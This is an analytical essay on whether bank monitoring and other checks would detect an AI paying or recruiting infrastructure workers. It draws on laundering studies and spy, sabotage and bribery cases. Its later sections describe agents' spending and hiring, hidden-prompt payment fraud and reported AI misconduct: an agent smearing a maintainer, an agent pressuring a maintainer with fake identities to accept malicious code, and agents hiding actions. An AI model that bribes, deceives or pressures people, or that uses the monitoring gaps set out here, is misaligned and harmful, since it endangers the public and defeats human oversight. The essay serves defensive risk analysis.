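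OCBC's software also benefited greatly from what the bank already knew. Of the 2,176 customer records in the original training data, 1,680 belonged to mules identified in police seizure orders or confirmed by analysts. Some of the 280 measures count earlier police orders against the customer, or the customer's dealings with people the bank had already reported. A company trying to find bribed technicians would have far fewer than 1,680 confirmed examples.

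Bribed technicians may also be harder to recognize than money mules. A mule's account has a distinctive pattern because the money has to leave again quickly. A technician who gets $8,000 can pay off his credit card or leave the money in his account.

### Pooling data across banks

Each bank sees only part of a payment chain, and better software at one bank doesn't change that. American banks share some information voluntarily under section 314(b), and their use of it has grown. According to FinCEN, more than 65,000 SARs mentioned the program in fiscal 2025, but that was only about 1.4% of the total.

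The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, has studied what systematic sharing could achieve. Its two main experiments used synthetic data. Software generated the customers and payments, and the researchers then added laundering schemes. Because the researchers know every criminal account, they can calculate a true detection rate, which nobody can do at a real bank, but the results depend on how realistic the schemes are.

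The earlier experiment, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), compared monitoring that used data from one bank, one country and several countries. Fixed rules at single banks caught at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning at single banks caught more than twice as many. A model that analyzed the network of payments across borders caught about 80%.

Most of the machine-learning models trained on labeled examples also produced fewer false alarms than rules at single banks did, about 40% fewer when run at single banks and about 75% fewer with data from a whole country. The larger cut is fourfold, which also falls short of the tenfold improvement in the workforce example.

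Aurora's design made the task easier than real monitoring. Every bank had complete data in the same format, no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days, and criminals never changed their methods. The schemes were also complex and spread money over several institutions, which is where pooling data should help most. The researchers hoped to protect customers' privacy by keeping all the shared data encrypted during the analysis, but the encrypted files were too large, so they had to combine encryption with other methods.

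The later experiment, *Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, used a more demanding comparison. It simulated a year of payments in one country, with 1.8 million accounts, about 1% of them criminal, spread across eight banks. The banks and the operator of the payment system all used machine learning. The banks had detailed information on their own customers, while the operator saw every payment in its network but knew little about the people involved.

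The researchers invented ten kinds of laundering scheme. They trained the software on seven of them, using the first nine months of data, and tested it on all ten in the last three months. In every test, the software flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts:

| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment operator alone | Banks using the operator's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven familiar kinds of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
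| Three new kinds | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Pooling raised the banks' detection rate by five percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. Because the software flagged about as many accounts as there were criminals, precision was about the same as the detection rate. When banks worked alone, a little over half of the accounts they flagged were innocent.

Aurora's gain was much larger mostly because its headline result compares advanced software using data from several countries with simple rules at a single bank, so it combines the effects of better software and wider data. Hertha used good software throughout and changed only the data, so its 12% is the better guide for a country deciding whether its banks should share more data.

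Hertha's results also depended heavily on the settings. When the payment operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of them were criminal, but it caught only about a fifth of all criminal accounts. With looser settings, it caught 51% of criminal accounts, but 73% of the accounts it flagged were innocent.

The BIS Innovation Hub compared its results with Europol's estimate that authorities recover less than 2% of laundered funds, and concluded that the results could be considered successful. This again confuses detection with recovery, since the simulated banks flagged accounts but never had to seize any money. The report adds that an objective benchmark is hard to find.

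Some of Hertha's other findings are discouraging for detecting an AI's payments. Software that had learned from past cases found 39% of the criminal accounts with the operator's data, but software that only looked for unusual activity found 6%. Flagging accounts at random would have found about 1%. Nobody has a collection of confirmed payments from AIs to utility workers, so a monitoring system might have to look for unusual payments or learn from other kinds of crime. Learning from other crimes seems more promising, because software trained on the seven familiar schemes found 31% of the accounts in the three new ones.

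The operator's data was also much less useful for schemes that involved few accounts, and a bribe may involve only two. Hertha didn't simulate business accounts, so it contains nothing like a transfer from a consulting company to a technician.

Neither project has yet shown what pooling would do with real payments. A second phase of the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, which was starting in July 2025, is meant to include real-world trials. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) also lacks a test on real payments. It tuned its software on synthetic data so that about 90% of alerts would be correct. According to the paper, users would have to recalibrate the software on real transactions before deciding whether to deploy it.

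### AI agents as investigators

Banks have also begun to use AI agents, language models that can run searches and decide what to look up next. Agents could make reviewing alerts much cheaper. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, according to the Omaha bank FNBO, agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. This is a customer's claim about speed, and it doesn't show that FNBO finds more crime. But a bank whose staff could review twice as many alerts would have less reason to raise its thresholds and let small payments through.

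The agents' speed is useful only if their conclusions are right, and the evidence on that is mixed. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports on a test of 14 AI models on anti-money-laundering investigations. The best model passed only 43%.

A more detailed academic test, *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), used 24 real cryptocurrency thefts from 2018 to 2025, with about five million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of payments. The researchers gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an average of 14 transfers from each case and asked it to find the rest of the stolen money's path.

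In one case, the agent started from nine known transfers and correctly identified 703 more, which gave it about 65% of the full path. On average across the 24 cases, 81% of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it found 60% of those it was looking for.

The 60% figure gives every case the same weight, regardless of size. The three largest thefts account for 98% of all the relevant transfers in the test, and the agent found less than 2% of the relevant transfers in those thefts. Across all cases, it found about 12,000 of 692,000, which is also less than 2%.

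In those three cases, at least 85% of the transfers the agent submitted were correct. But it had seen less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers when it stopped, and its answers left out between about a quarter and a little over half of those. Each investigation had a limit of 50 rounds of searching. More rounds, or a better record of which branches the agent had yet to explore, might improve the result considerably. Newer models also seem better at keeping track of their evidence. In the largest case by number of records, the 2025 theft from the Bybit exchange, GPT-6 Astra's final answer included about half of the relevant transfers it had seen, while the answers from three versions of the older GPT-5.6 included less than 5%.

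In one small case, the agent instead returned far too many transfers. It found 94% of the relevant ones, but they made up only 8% of its answer. Some of the extra transfers may have been part of the crime, since Fu and colleagues took the correct answers from earlier studies that may not have traced every transfer.

As with a 314(a) request, the agent started from a crime that was already known. It would be most useful against an AI's payments after someone had found one of them. Starting from the technician's $8,000, an agent might be able to trace where the consulting company got its money and whom else it had paid. Getting the data would be harder than on Ethereum, because bank records aren't public and investigators would need a legal order for each new bank.

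## The record on bribed staff, spies and paid saboteurs

An investigator who has found one illicit payment can often find others, but someone first has to notice the payment or the person who took it. Cases of bribed workers, spies and paid saboteurs are closer to the technician's $8,000 payment than the banking statistics are. There are far fewer of these cases, but in several it is clear what first exposed the recruit and how much the payment records contributed.

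### How a recruitment payment differs from laundered money

Unlike a launderer, who is trying to return money to the criminal who made it, a recruiter is trying to pay someone who may not have done anything wrong yet.

| | Laundering | Recruitment payment |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Back to the criminal, disguised as honest income | Away from the payer, to someone who will do something in return |
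| Size | Often large, because profitable crimes produce a lot of money | Whatever the recruit will accept, which may be a few hundred dollars |
| Number | Usually many transfers, for as long as the crime continues | Possibly only one |
| Origin of the money | Crime | Possibly a lawful business or savings |
| Timing | After the crime | Possibly before the act it pays for |

Most of these differences make a recruitment payment harder for a bank to recognize. A single payment, for example, creates no pattern like the rapid flow of money through a mule's account. If the payer earned the money honestly, the bank will find nothing wrong with its source. Bribing the technician may itself be a crime, but the bank could recognize the crime only if it knew what the payment was for.

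Banks also give small payments less attention. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, notes that money laundering has to involve large transactions, so banks can safely ignore many of the small ones. A bank looking for bribes would have to check those small transactions too.

A recruit may be easier to spot than a launderer. He is usually a real person with a steady income, so an odd payment stands out more in his account than it would in a shell company's. The recruiter also has to approach people, and some will refuse and report it.

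Recruitment payments can be large or come late. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames may have received about $2.5 million from Moscow over almost nine years, and some people now recruiting saboteurs for Russia promise to pay only after the job is done.

### Paid saboteurs in Europe

European governments attribute a wave of arson, vandalism and spying since 2022 to Russian intelligence, which increasingly hires amateurs online to carry it out. The fullest public account of how these recruits are paid is *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published in January 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. It cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which counted two cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

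Recruiters offer little money for most jobs. They have offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for serious crimes such as murder. Experts whom RUSI consulted described payments of a few hundred to a few thousand euros, and one said that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay recruits in Western Europe. A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland.

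Some recruits never get the money. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 was promised €10,000 but received only a used vehicle, so even perfect monitoring of his bank account would have found no payment.

RUSI describes two payments in more detail. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, received about $600 in Bitcoin in 2024 for reconnaissance in Poland, probably from a handler in Russia's Federal Security Service. Analysts later traced the money part of the way back, but not to a particular sender, which shows how hard it can be to trace a small payment. RUSI doesn't say how the authorities came across Pavan, so it's unclear whether anyone noticed the payment at the time.

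The other case involved three saboteurs in Europe, who each received about $1,000 in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. All three payments came from the same wallet, the cryptocurrency equivalent of an account, which probably belonged to a broker in Ukraine. No single payment was remarkable, but the shared wallet showed that the three had the same paymaster. Investigators who learned this after a first arrest could have searched for the other two. RUSI suggests that they could even use such patterns to identify new saboteurs as the payments arrive, if they get the information in time. The example comes from someone in the blockchain tracing industry, which sells this kind of analysis.

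According to RUSI, the authorities usually identify the wallets and payment channels only after they have arrested someone. So the payment records mostly confirm a suspicion that came from other sources, and then help investigators map the network. RUSI found the payment chains in these cases simple and generally unsophisticated, so clever concealment doesn't explain why they were identified so late.

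This is a poor result for financial monitoring as a whole, but it reflects less badly on banks. Cryptocurrency is the most common way of paying saboteurs, so many of the payments never passed through a bank's monitoring system. Some went through ordinary bank accounts, often held by intermediaries who appeared to have legitimate professions. European banks had to report suspicious payments of any size, but a bank first has to find a payment suspicious.

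Other methods have caught saboteurs earlier. RUSI reports that the Polish authorities have stopped many arson attempts before anyone lit a fire, though it doesn't attribute this to financial leads. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) reports that Estonia's security service says it watches the messaging app Telegram, where much of the recruiting takes place. It also quotes Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, who called the criminals working for Russia unreliable and unprofessional and said that "usually we are able to roll them up pretty effectively." Moore had an interest in sounding confident, but careless recruits are probably easier to catch.

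The reporters also posed as a 26-year-old Estonian land surveyor seeking extra income and answered a recruiting advertisement on Telegram. The recruiter soon offered $10,000 for burning a military vehicle, to be paid in cryptocurrency afterward. Officials at four security agencies said the conversation closely resembled real cases they had seen.

Monitoring payments can't prevent an attack that is paid for afterwards. By the time a bank or a blockchain analyst could have flagged the surveyor's $10,000, the vehicle had already burned, although the police might have caught him before his next job. An Estonian security expert called this kind of recruiting "trash fishing," because few people take the bait but trying costs almost nothing. It also exposes the recruiter, since everyone who refuses is a potential witness.

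RUSI's evidence has serious limits. It comes mainly from one workshop in Warsaw in November 2025, attended by unnamed police, academics, journalists and policy experts, and from interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. RUSI acknowledges gaps in the financial information, legal limits on what officials can disclose, and doubts about who was behind some of the attacks. Its finding that investigators usually discover payment channels after arrests is therefore a judgment by well-informed people, with no published count to support it.

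Most of the saboteurs, unlike the technician, were outsiders who needed only a can of paint or a lighter, and several were teenagers or migrants short of money. Someone with a badge, a salary and a career to lose would probably want more than $1,000, and a larger payment might be easier to notice.

### Would guidance help banks?

Banks have had little official help in recognizing these payments. The consultant Matthew McGlynn complained in *Why banks need guidance on Russian sabotage financing* (2026) that Western governments had issued no alerts or lists of warning signs. Britain's 2025 national risk assessment, on which firms there base their controls, doesn't treat sabotage finance as a separate threat, and the forms for reporting suspicious transactions have no specific way to flag it. A bank employee who has never read a description of such a payment could easily miss one. McGlynn once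 led Britain's work against Russian illicit finance and now works with RUSI, so his article isn't independent support for RUSI's findings.

McGlynn models his proposal on the response to the September 11 attacks. FATF, the global standard-setter, issued eight special recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001, and work on warning signs followed. He wants FATF to do the same for sabotage within months, using evidence from countries such as Ukraine and Poland.

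That earlier effort had disappointing results, at least in its first years. The FBI studied the hijackers' finances and found some distinguishing features, such as arriving at banks in groups and spending a lot on flight schools and first-class airfare. The 9/11 Commission's staff thought this profile might help catch another plot exactly like the first, but little else. The New York Clearinghouse, a group of the largest banks, worked with government investigators for two years to create a financial profile of terrorist operatives and concluded that they couldn't. FinCEN published an analysis of five possible cases of terrorist fund-raising, but the staff thought the analysis was of little use against a sophisticated operation.

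General warning signs may also fail for sabotage payments, because these too look like many innocent ones. Specific information is more promising. If the police told banks and exchanges which account had paid the first saboteur, those firms could find the others it had paid without needing a profile.

### The hijackers' bank accounts

The September 11 attacks are the clearest case of banks missing payments for a plot they could hardly have recognized. The operation cost an estimated $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of that passed through American bank accounts over nearly two years, or only about $16,000 for each of the 19 hijackers. Like a recruitment payment, the money was modest and came before the crime, although it wasn't a bribe, because the hijackers were already committed.

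The September 11 hijackers received about $130,000 by wire from the United Arab Emirates and Germany, in amounts between $5,000 and $70,000. They opened accounts in their real names, made large deposits and then many small withdrawals, and looked like other foreign students. No bank filed a suspicious activity report on them. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that "even with benefit of hindsight, none of them should have."

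A bank branch refused to cash a check for one of the hijackers, Marwan al Shehhi, because his identity documents showed different addresses, and the bank issued an internal alert to watch his account for fraud. The bank had no reason to connect the mismatch with terrorism, and nothing came of the alert.

The same records would have been very useful to anyone who already had a name. By August 2001, the US government had reason to believe that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were al Qaeda operatives in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until the day before the attacks. They paid for hotel rooms with debit cards, and on August 27 al Hazmi used his to buy tickets for the flight he later helped hijack. The Commission's staff thought the FBI could have found the two men if it had obtained these records quickly enough,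 and might then have linked them to others on the same flight.

Congress did not authorize searches under section 314(a) until October 2001. Even if they had been available earlier, a name sent to banks in late August might have produced a match only days before the September 11 attacks, because banks have two weeks to answer.

The staff said the banks failed because they had the wrong information. What a bank knows about its customers' finances is often enough to recognize that a pensioner's large cash deposits are suspicious, but not to identify a flight student sent by al Qaeda. This explanation applies only partly to the technician, because his bank can compare the $8,000 with his salary. The hijackers had no salary history for comparison, and incoming wire transfers were normal for the students they claimed to be.

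### Aldrich Ames

Ames is a closer match for the technician because he was a long-serving employee who sold the access his job gave him. He offered to spy for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985, while working on the CIA's Soviet operations. The KGB first paid him $50,000 and later usually paid him $20,000 to $50,000 in cash at a time. He betrayed dozens of operations, and the Soviet Union executed ten of the CIA's agents. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

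The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) shows how much of the money the KGB paid Ames appeared in Treasury records. Ames usually tried to keep his deposits below $10,000, the threshold at which banks file a currency transaction report. But he deposited $13,000 in cash in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and exchanged Italian lire for about $22,000 when he returned from a posting in Rome in 1989. The Treasury had records of all three transactions. They covered about $50,000, less than 3% of the $1.8 million that the KGB had paid him by May 1989. Still, the government had a record of a suspicious deposit in 1985, the year he started spying.

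No one connected the records with espionage until November 1989, when a CIA employee who knew Ames well reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and had just bought a $540,000 house. He said the money came from his wife's family, but the employee knew they weren't rich. An investigator then asked for any records of large cash transactions and received the three matches in January 1990.

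Even then, the inquiry took years:

- In January 1990, the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads to follow.
- In April 1991, Ames passed a lie detector test. The examiners knew there was a question about his money but didn't ask specifically about it.
- In July 1991, a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that his wife's family was well connected and financially stable. The CIA put the inquiry on hold that fall.
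- In 1992, a joint team from the CIA and FBI finally obtained his bank and credit card records. They showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits that his salary couldn't explain.

The team made its decisive finding when it compared the deposits with the dates on which Ames had met a Soviet diplomat and saw that many matched. Until then, family wealth or even drug smuggling could have explained the money. Banks could not have made this comparison because they did not know about the meetings.

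The investigator was understandably cautious about unexplained wealth, because he had recently been wrong about it. In 1988, a tip that another CIA employee was spending far more than he earned led to a year-long investigation, which took up much of the time of the only investigator assigned to the search for the spy. The money turned out to come from his spouse's inheritance, an explanation very similar to the cover story Ames used.

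Transaction monitoring might do better today, because banks began filing SARs only in 1996, two years after Ames's arrest. After a meeting with his handler in October 1992, Ames made 12 cash deposits at two banks, totaling $86,700. They averaged about $7,200, an amount that even the simple daily list in the bank examiners' manual would pick up. A modern bank would have a good chance of noticing that he was splitting up his deposits. But it would probably suspect him of hiding drug money or evading tax, and the report might not reach his employer.

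### Bribed contractors at Coinbase

In 2025, criminals bribed customer support workers outside the United States to copy customer data from Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. On May 11, the company received a demand for $20 million in return for not publishing the data (Paganini, 2025, *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*). The data belonged to fewer than 1% of Coinbase's users, but the company estimated that the incident could cost it up to $400 million (Bloomberg, 2025, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*).

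The first suspicion in this case came from monitoring the workers' behavior on the company's computers. Coinbase told regulators, in a passage quoted in Molly White's newsletter, that its security systems had independently detected staff looking at data "without business need" in the months before the demand. The company had dismissed the people involved when it discovered this. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone noticed the bribes themselves.

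An employer can recognize some suspicious behavior that a bank can't. Coinbase knew which records a support worker needed for a customer's request, so it could tell when the worker opened others. A power grid operator could similarly compare its technicians' logins and badge records with their work orders. Unlike the monitoring in the workforce example, this wouldn't require access to anyone's bank account.

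Access monitoring didn't prevent the damage at Coinbase, though. The company caught individual workers, but the people paying them still collected enough data to attempt the extortion. Monitoring also detects a recruit only after he starts misusing his access. If a technician's first improper act is to shut down a substation, there may be no earlier misuse to find.

Coinbase's support workers reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to White, so even a modest bribe would have been large compared with their pay. It might stand out in a worker's bank account if the bank compared it with his salary, but it would also be harder to refuse.

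### How corruption usually comes to light

Famous cases may be unusual, so larger collections are a useful comparison. The biggest is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), an analysis by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. ACFE members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Of these cases, 45% involved corruption, a category that includes bribery and conflicts of interest.

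Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, and automated monitoring of transactions or data 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Banks and other financial institutions supplied 3% of the tips, so their tips exposed a little over 1% of all the frauds.

These figures fit the Ames case, where a colleague noticed before any system did. But they don't directly measure how well banks detect bribes. Most of the cases involved theft from the employer, and the automated monitoring mainly covered the organizations' own transactions and data. A bribe from an outsider may not appear in the employer's books, so automated monitoring of those books could be even less useful for detecting bribes than the 3% figure suggests.

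Tips also tend to come late. The typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with seven months for one found by automated monitoring. Monitoring found few of the frauds, and it may have found them sooner because it is better at detecting the kinds that leave early traces in the accounts.

ACFE also found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, but such signs are of limited use for detection because many honest employees show them too. The CIA employee with the inheritance, for example, looked just as suspicious as Ames.

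International bribery cases seem at first to contradict the finding about tips. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, analyzed 427 concluded cases of bribing foreign officials. According to a summary in NAVEX Global's *Pinpointing Your International Bribery Risks*, whistleblowers started only 2% of the cases, while companies reported themselves in 31%. Of those companies, 31% had discovered the bribery through internal audits and 28% while examining a business they were buying or merging with.

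Much of the difference probably arises because ACFE's figures cover how an organization learned of a fraud, while the OECD's cover how the authorities learned of a bribe. If an accountant warns her company about a bribe and the company then tells prosecutors, ACFE would count the case as a tip and the OECD would count it as a self-report. Banks could have played some part in the OECD's cases, since two-thirds of them began in other ways. The OECD's figures also concern companies that paid bribes, often to win contracts. A company has accounts to audit and may hope for leniency if it confesses, whereas a secret paymaster has no such reason to come forward.

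The most direct figures on bank reports come from FinCEN, which reports that 27.4% of the FBI's active public corruption investigations have a link to a SAR or CTR, compared with 47.6% for organized drug crime and 15.1% for international terrorism. Banks may see more of the money from drug dealing than of the money behind corruption and terrorism, which would explain this ranking, but it could also reflect differences in how each program uses the reports.

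A link doesn't show that a report started the case, and the number of FBI cases that began with reports is unknown. At IRS Criminal Investigation, for every seven or eight cases in which the main suspect had a filing, about one case began with a filing. If the same ratio held for the FBI's corruption cases, a little under 4% of them would have begun with reports. That is a rough guess, since tax investigators depend more on financial records than most investigators do, but it is similar to the 3% that ACFE found for automated monitoring.

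### Cases that nobody discovered

All of these collections leave out bribes that nobody discovered, so they can't show what share of all bribes bank monitoring catches. Suppose recruiters pay 100 workers, and tips expose 16 of them and bank monitoring exposes four. Monitoring would have exposed 20% of the known cases but only 4% of the bribed workers. If recruiters had paid only 25 workers, the known cases would look the same, but monitoring would have caught 16% of the bribed workers.

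Turning the share of known cases that monitoring exposed into a detection rate therefore requires an estimate of how many cases remain hidden, and nobody has one for bribed infrastructure workers. For sabotage, OCCRP suggests that there are probably many undiscovered recruitment attempts for every successful prosecution. That seems likely, but many of those attempts may have ended because the recruit lost interest, so they can't all be counted as missed payments.

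The record can also leave out monitoring's successes. If a bank rejects a suspicious transfer and the recruit gives up, there may be no crime to investigate and no case to count. If a SAR leads the police to a spy, secrecy rules may keep the bank's role out of the public account, which may credit a tip instead. Official inquiries also tend to study serious failures. The Senate committee wrote about Ames because he had escaped detection for almost nine years. It would have had little reason to write about a spy caught early because his bank reported his first deposit.

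The hijackers are a partial exception to the problem of hidden cases, because the attacks exposed all 19 of them whether or not a bank had suspected anything. Investigators could then check their accounts, and found that banks had filed no SARs on any of them, so the detection rate for that group was zero. But the 19 were part of one plot and used their accounts in similar ways, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 independent cases would be. The sample also couldn't have included a plot that failed because a bank had reported it.

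Sabotage cases could eventually provide a better sample. Courts in Poland, Lithuania, Estonia and Britain have convicted people who worked for Russia. Those countries' financial intelligence units could check how many of these recruits a bank had reported before the police suspected them. They would need to exclude cases that began with a bank's report, and to count separately the recruits whom Russia paid through a bank, since no bank could have noticed a payment made in cash or with a used car. RUSI's study does not include such a count.

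## Whether the low yield carries over to payments from an AI

The paymasters in all of these cases were human. Anyone who concludes that banks would also miss an AI's payments is reasoning by analogy, in roughly five steps:

1. Controls intercept less than 1% or 2% of criminal money.
2. That share is about the chance that someone notices a given illicit payment.
3. Payments to infrastructure workers are no easier to notice than other illicit payments.
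4. An AI could pay people at least as discreetly as human criminals do.
5. Monitoring would therefore almost never catch an AI that was paying infrastructure workers.

### From seized money to noticed payments

The first step is fairly safe, because the share would be small even if the official estimates were far off. Specialists distrust those estimates, and Europol's 2023 figures are consistent with a share as high as 4.4%.

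The second step is wrong as it stands, because authorities often fail to seize money that a bank has flagged. It could still be defended by counting a payment as noticed only if an investigator looks into it, since an alert that nobody acts on does nothing to protect a power station.

On that definition, the chance could be tiny even with good software. Suppose a bank's software flags half of all recruitment payments. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, banks filed reports on about 4% of alerts, and investigators contacted the bank after 4% of those reports. If the same rates applied to alerts about recruitment payments, the chance of an investigator asking about a given payment would be 50% × 4% × 4%, or 0.08%.

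That is probably too pessimistic, because most alerts are false and reviewers should do better with the true ones. If they reported 80% of the bribes that the software flagged, the chance would be 50% × 80% × 4%, or 1.6%. Both results leave out investigators who read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

These chances are about as low as the share of criminal money that authorities seize, but partly for different reasons. Here the software finds half of the bribes, and people then discard nearly all of what it finds. Hiring more investigators would therefore help a good deal, but it would achieve little if banks couldn't recognize the payments.

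### How visible a payment to a worker is

A recruitment payment can be small, happen only once and come from a legal source, which supports the third step. The September 11 hijackers' accounts looked so ordinary that investigators didn't blame the banks for missing them. In the BIS Innovation Hub's simulation, software that looked only for unusual activity found 6% of criminal accounts.

However, odd income stands out in an account with a regular salary, and the earlier workforce example shows that monitoring everyone with access to a site could be quite manageable for someone who could see their accounts. The third step therefore describes what banks do now reasonably well, but it is much less reasonable as a claim about what an operator and the banks could do together.

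An AI also might not need to bribe anyone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that AI agents could commit crimes by hiring people who don't know that their task is part of a crime. A worker who thinks the job is honest would have no reason to hide the payment, and his bank would see ordinary freelance income.

However, an AI can get people to do only so much by deceiving them. Someone might photograph a building for a stranger without wondering why, but a technician knows he isn't supposed to give a stranger his access codes. An experienced worker is most likely to recognize the most dangerous requests. For those, an AI would probably have to pay him enough to overcome his doubts, and a larger payment is more likely to look strange in his account.

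### What AI agents can do with money

As of late 2026, AI agents can hold and spend money in several ways, but a person or company normally owns the money and sets the limits.

In September 2026, the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that an agent can hold. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), Ant verifies which agent is using the account and watches its transactions as they happen, and the business can intervene. Ant also covers all losses caused by malicious prompts or by the agent misreading an instruction. Ant therefore has a financial reason to watch what agents do, at least where a customer might complain.

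Coinbase offers cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents. The owner can limit how much an agent spends per session and per transaction (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*). The wallets also screen transactions and are supposed to block high-risk ones automatically (Financial IT, *Coinbase Unveils ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Agents*). Card companies are entering the market too. Mastercard, for example, has formed partnerships with OpenAI and Tencent (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

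Most payments that agents make are tiny. One popular system, x402, lets software pay automatically for online services such as data or computing. In its first seven months it handled more than 100 million payments worth $24 million, according to *A402* (2026), a paper that proposes a more secure alternative. The average payment was about 24 cents, so a payment of $8,000 would be more than 30,000 times the average. *A402* also notes that blockchain payments suit agents partly because ordinary customer checks assume a legal or physical identity, which an agent may lack.

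Invezz (2026) reports FATF's view that activity on public blockchains remains traceable, although addresses don't reveal who owns them. An investigator who had linked one address to the technician could look up its other payments without a subpoena, but would still have to find out who controlled the address that paid him.

Some designers want to give agents permission to spend someone else's money instead of giving them their own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that businesses should do this. Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBank*, propose a system that lets agents spend from pooled funds under written mandates from their owners, with limits that cap the loss if someone steals an agent's keys.

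Such limits protect the owner's money, but they don't screen for bribery. If a company authorizes an agent to pay consultants up to $10,000, an $8,000 payment to the technician would be within its limit. The controls can also fail. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two campaigns in which attackers hid instructions on websites and got agents to make payments their owners hadn't authorized. Humans ran both campaigns, but an agent that misbehaved on its own could misuse the same spending power.

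### Agents that hire people

AI agents can already post physical jobs and pay people to do them on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. By the site's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Krook notes that agents can also use ordinary freelance sites such as Upwork once a user gives them card details or a login.

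The best data on these jobs come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which covers all 303 advertisements publicly visible on RentAHuman on one day in February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 99 of the advertisements were posted through channels built for software instead of the ordinary website. One account posted 20 advertisements, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. But a person may have been behind any of the advertisements, and some automated posters may have used the ordinary website.

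Few people seem to have found work. Posters had marked 37 of the jobs as completed, but 35 of those showed no hires. The data cover only the site's first two weeks, so the market may have grown since.

Workers couldn't tell who was hiring them, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who had used the software channels. A worker who took a job from an AI might never find out, and his bank might not either.

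A hiring site, unlike a bank, has a description of the work. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 advertisements, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive. That precision of 98% is far higher than in the earlier example of bank monitoring, but it is surely overstated, because they wrote the rules after studying the same advertisements. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because their breakdown by type of abuse adds up to only 35 cases. Still, the text of a job offer can make a payment's purpose obvious, which an amount and two account numbers can't do.

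### Known cases of AIs paying or pressuring people

There is no known case of an AI bribing an infrastructure worker. The known payments from AIs to people are harmless. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. An advertisement in Mehta and Deshkumar's data was for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook quotes what seems to be the same request, in which the item was a cold Pepsi. RentAHuman says in its profile at the investment firm Y Combinator that it is also involved in running a laundromat managed by an AI.

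AIs have pressured people in more worrying ways. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reports on a 2025 experiment with 16 leading models, in which agents with access to a simulated company's emails acted against their employer. In a real case in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews changes to a widely used piece of software, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that it was likely no human had told the agent to do this. The agent's operator later came forward, so the agent wasn't acting entirely on its own.

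The closest case to corrupting a worker happened in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills run by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused.

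The agent's goal was the same as a briber's, to get someone with special access to misuse it. AISI's report doesn't mention any offer of money. The conditions were also unusual, because the agent had internet access and some safety filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI hadn't authorized, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agents exceeded their instructions and tried to hide something. But according to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, none of them effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from the logs, so routine checks could have caught every case.

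This is some evidence against the idea that AIs are good at covering their tracks, but the collection, like the record of human bribery, would probably omit any agent that had erased the evidence. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or failed to report much more severe incidents. It also collected most of its cases in early 2026, and newer models may be better at hiding what they do.

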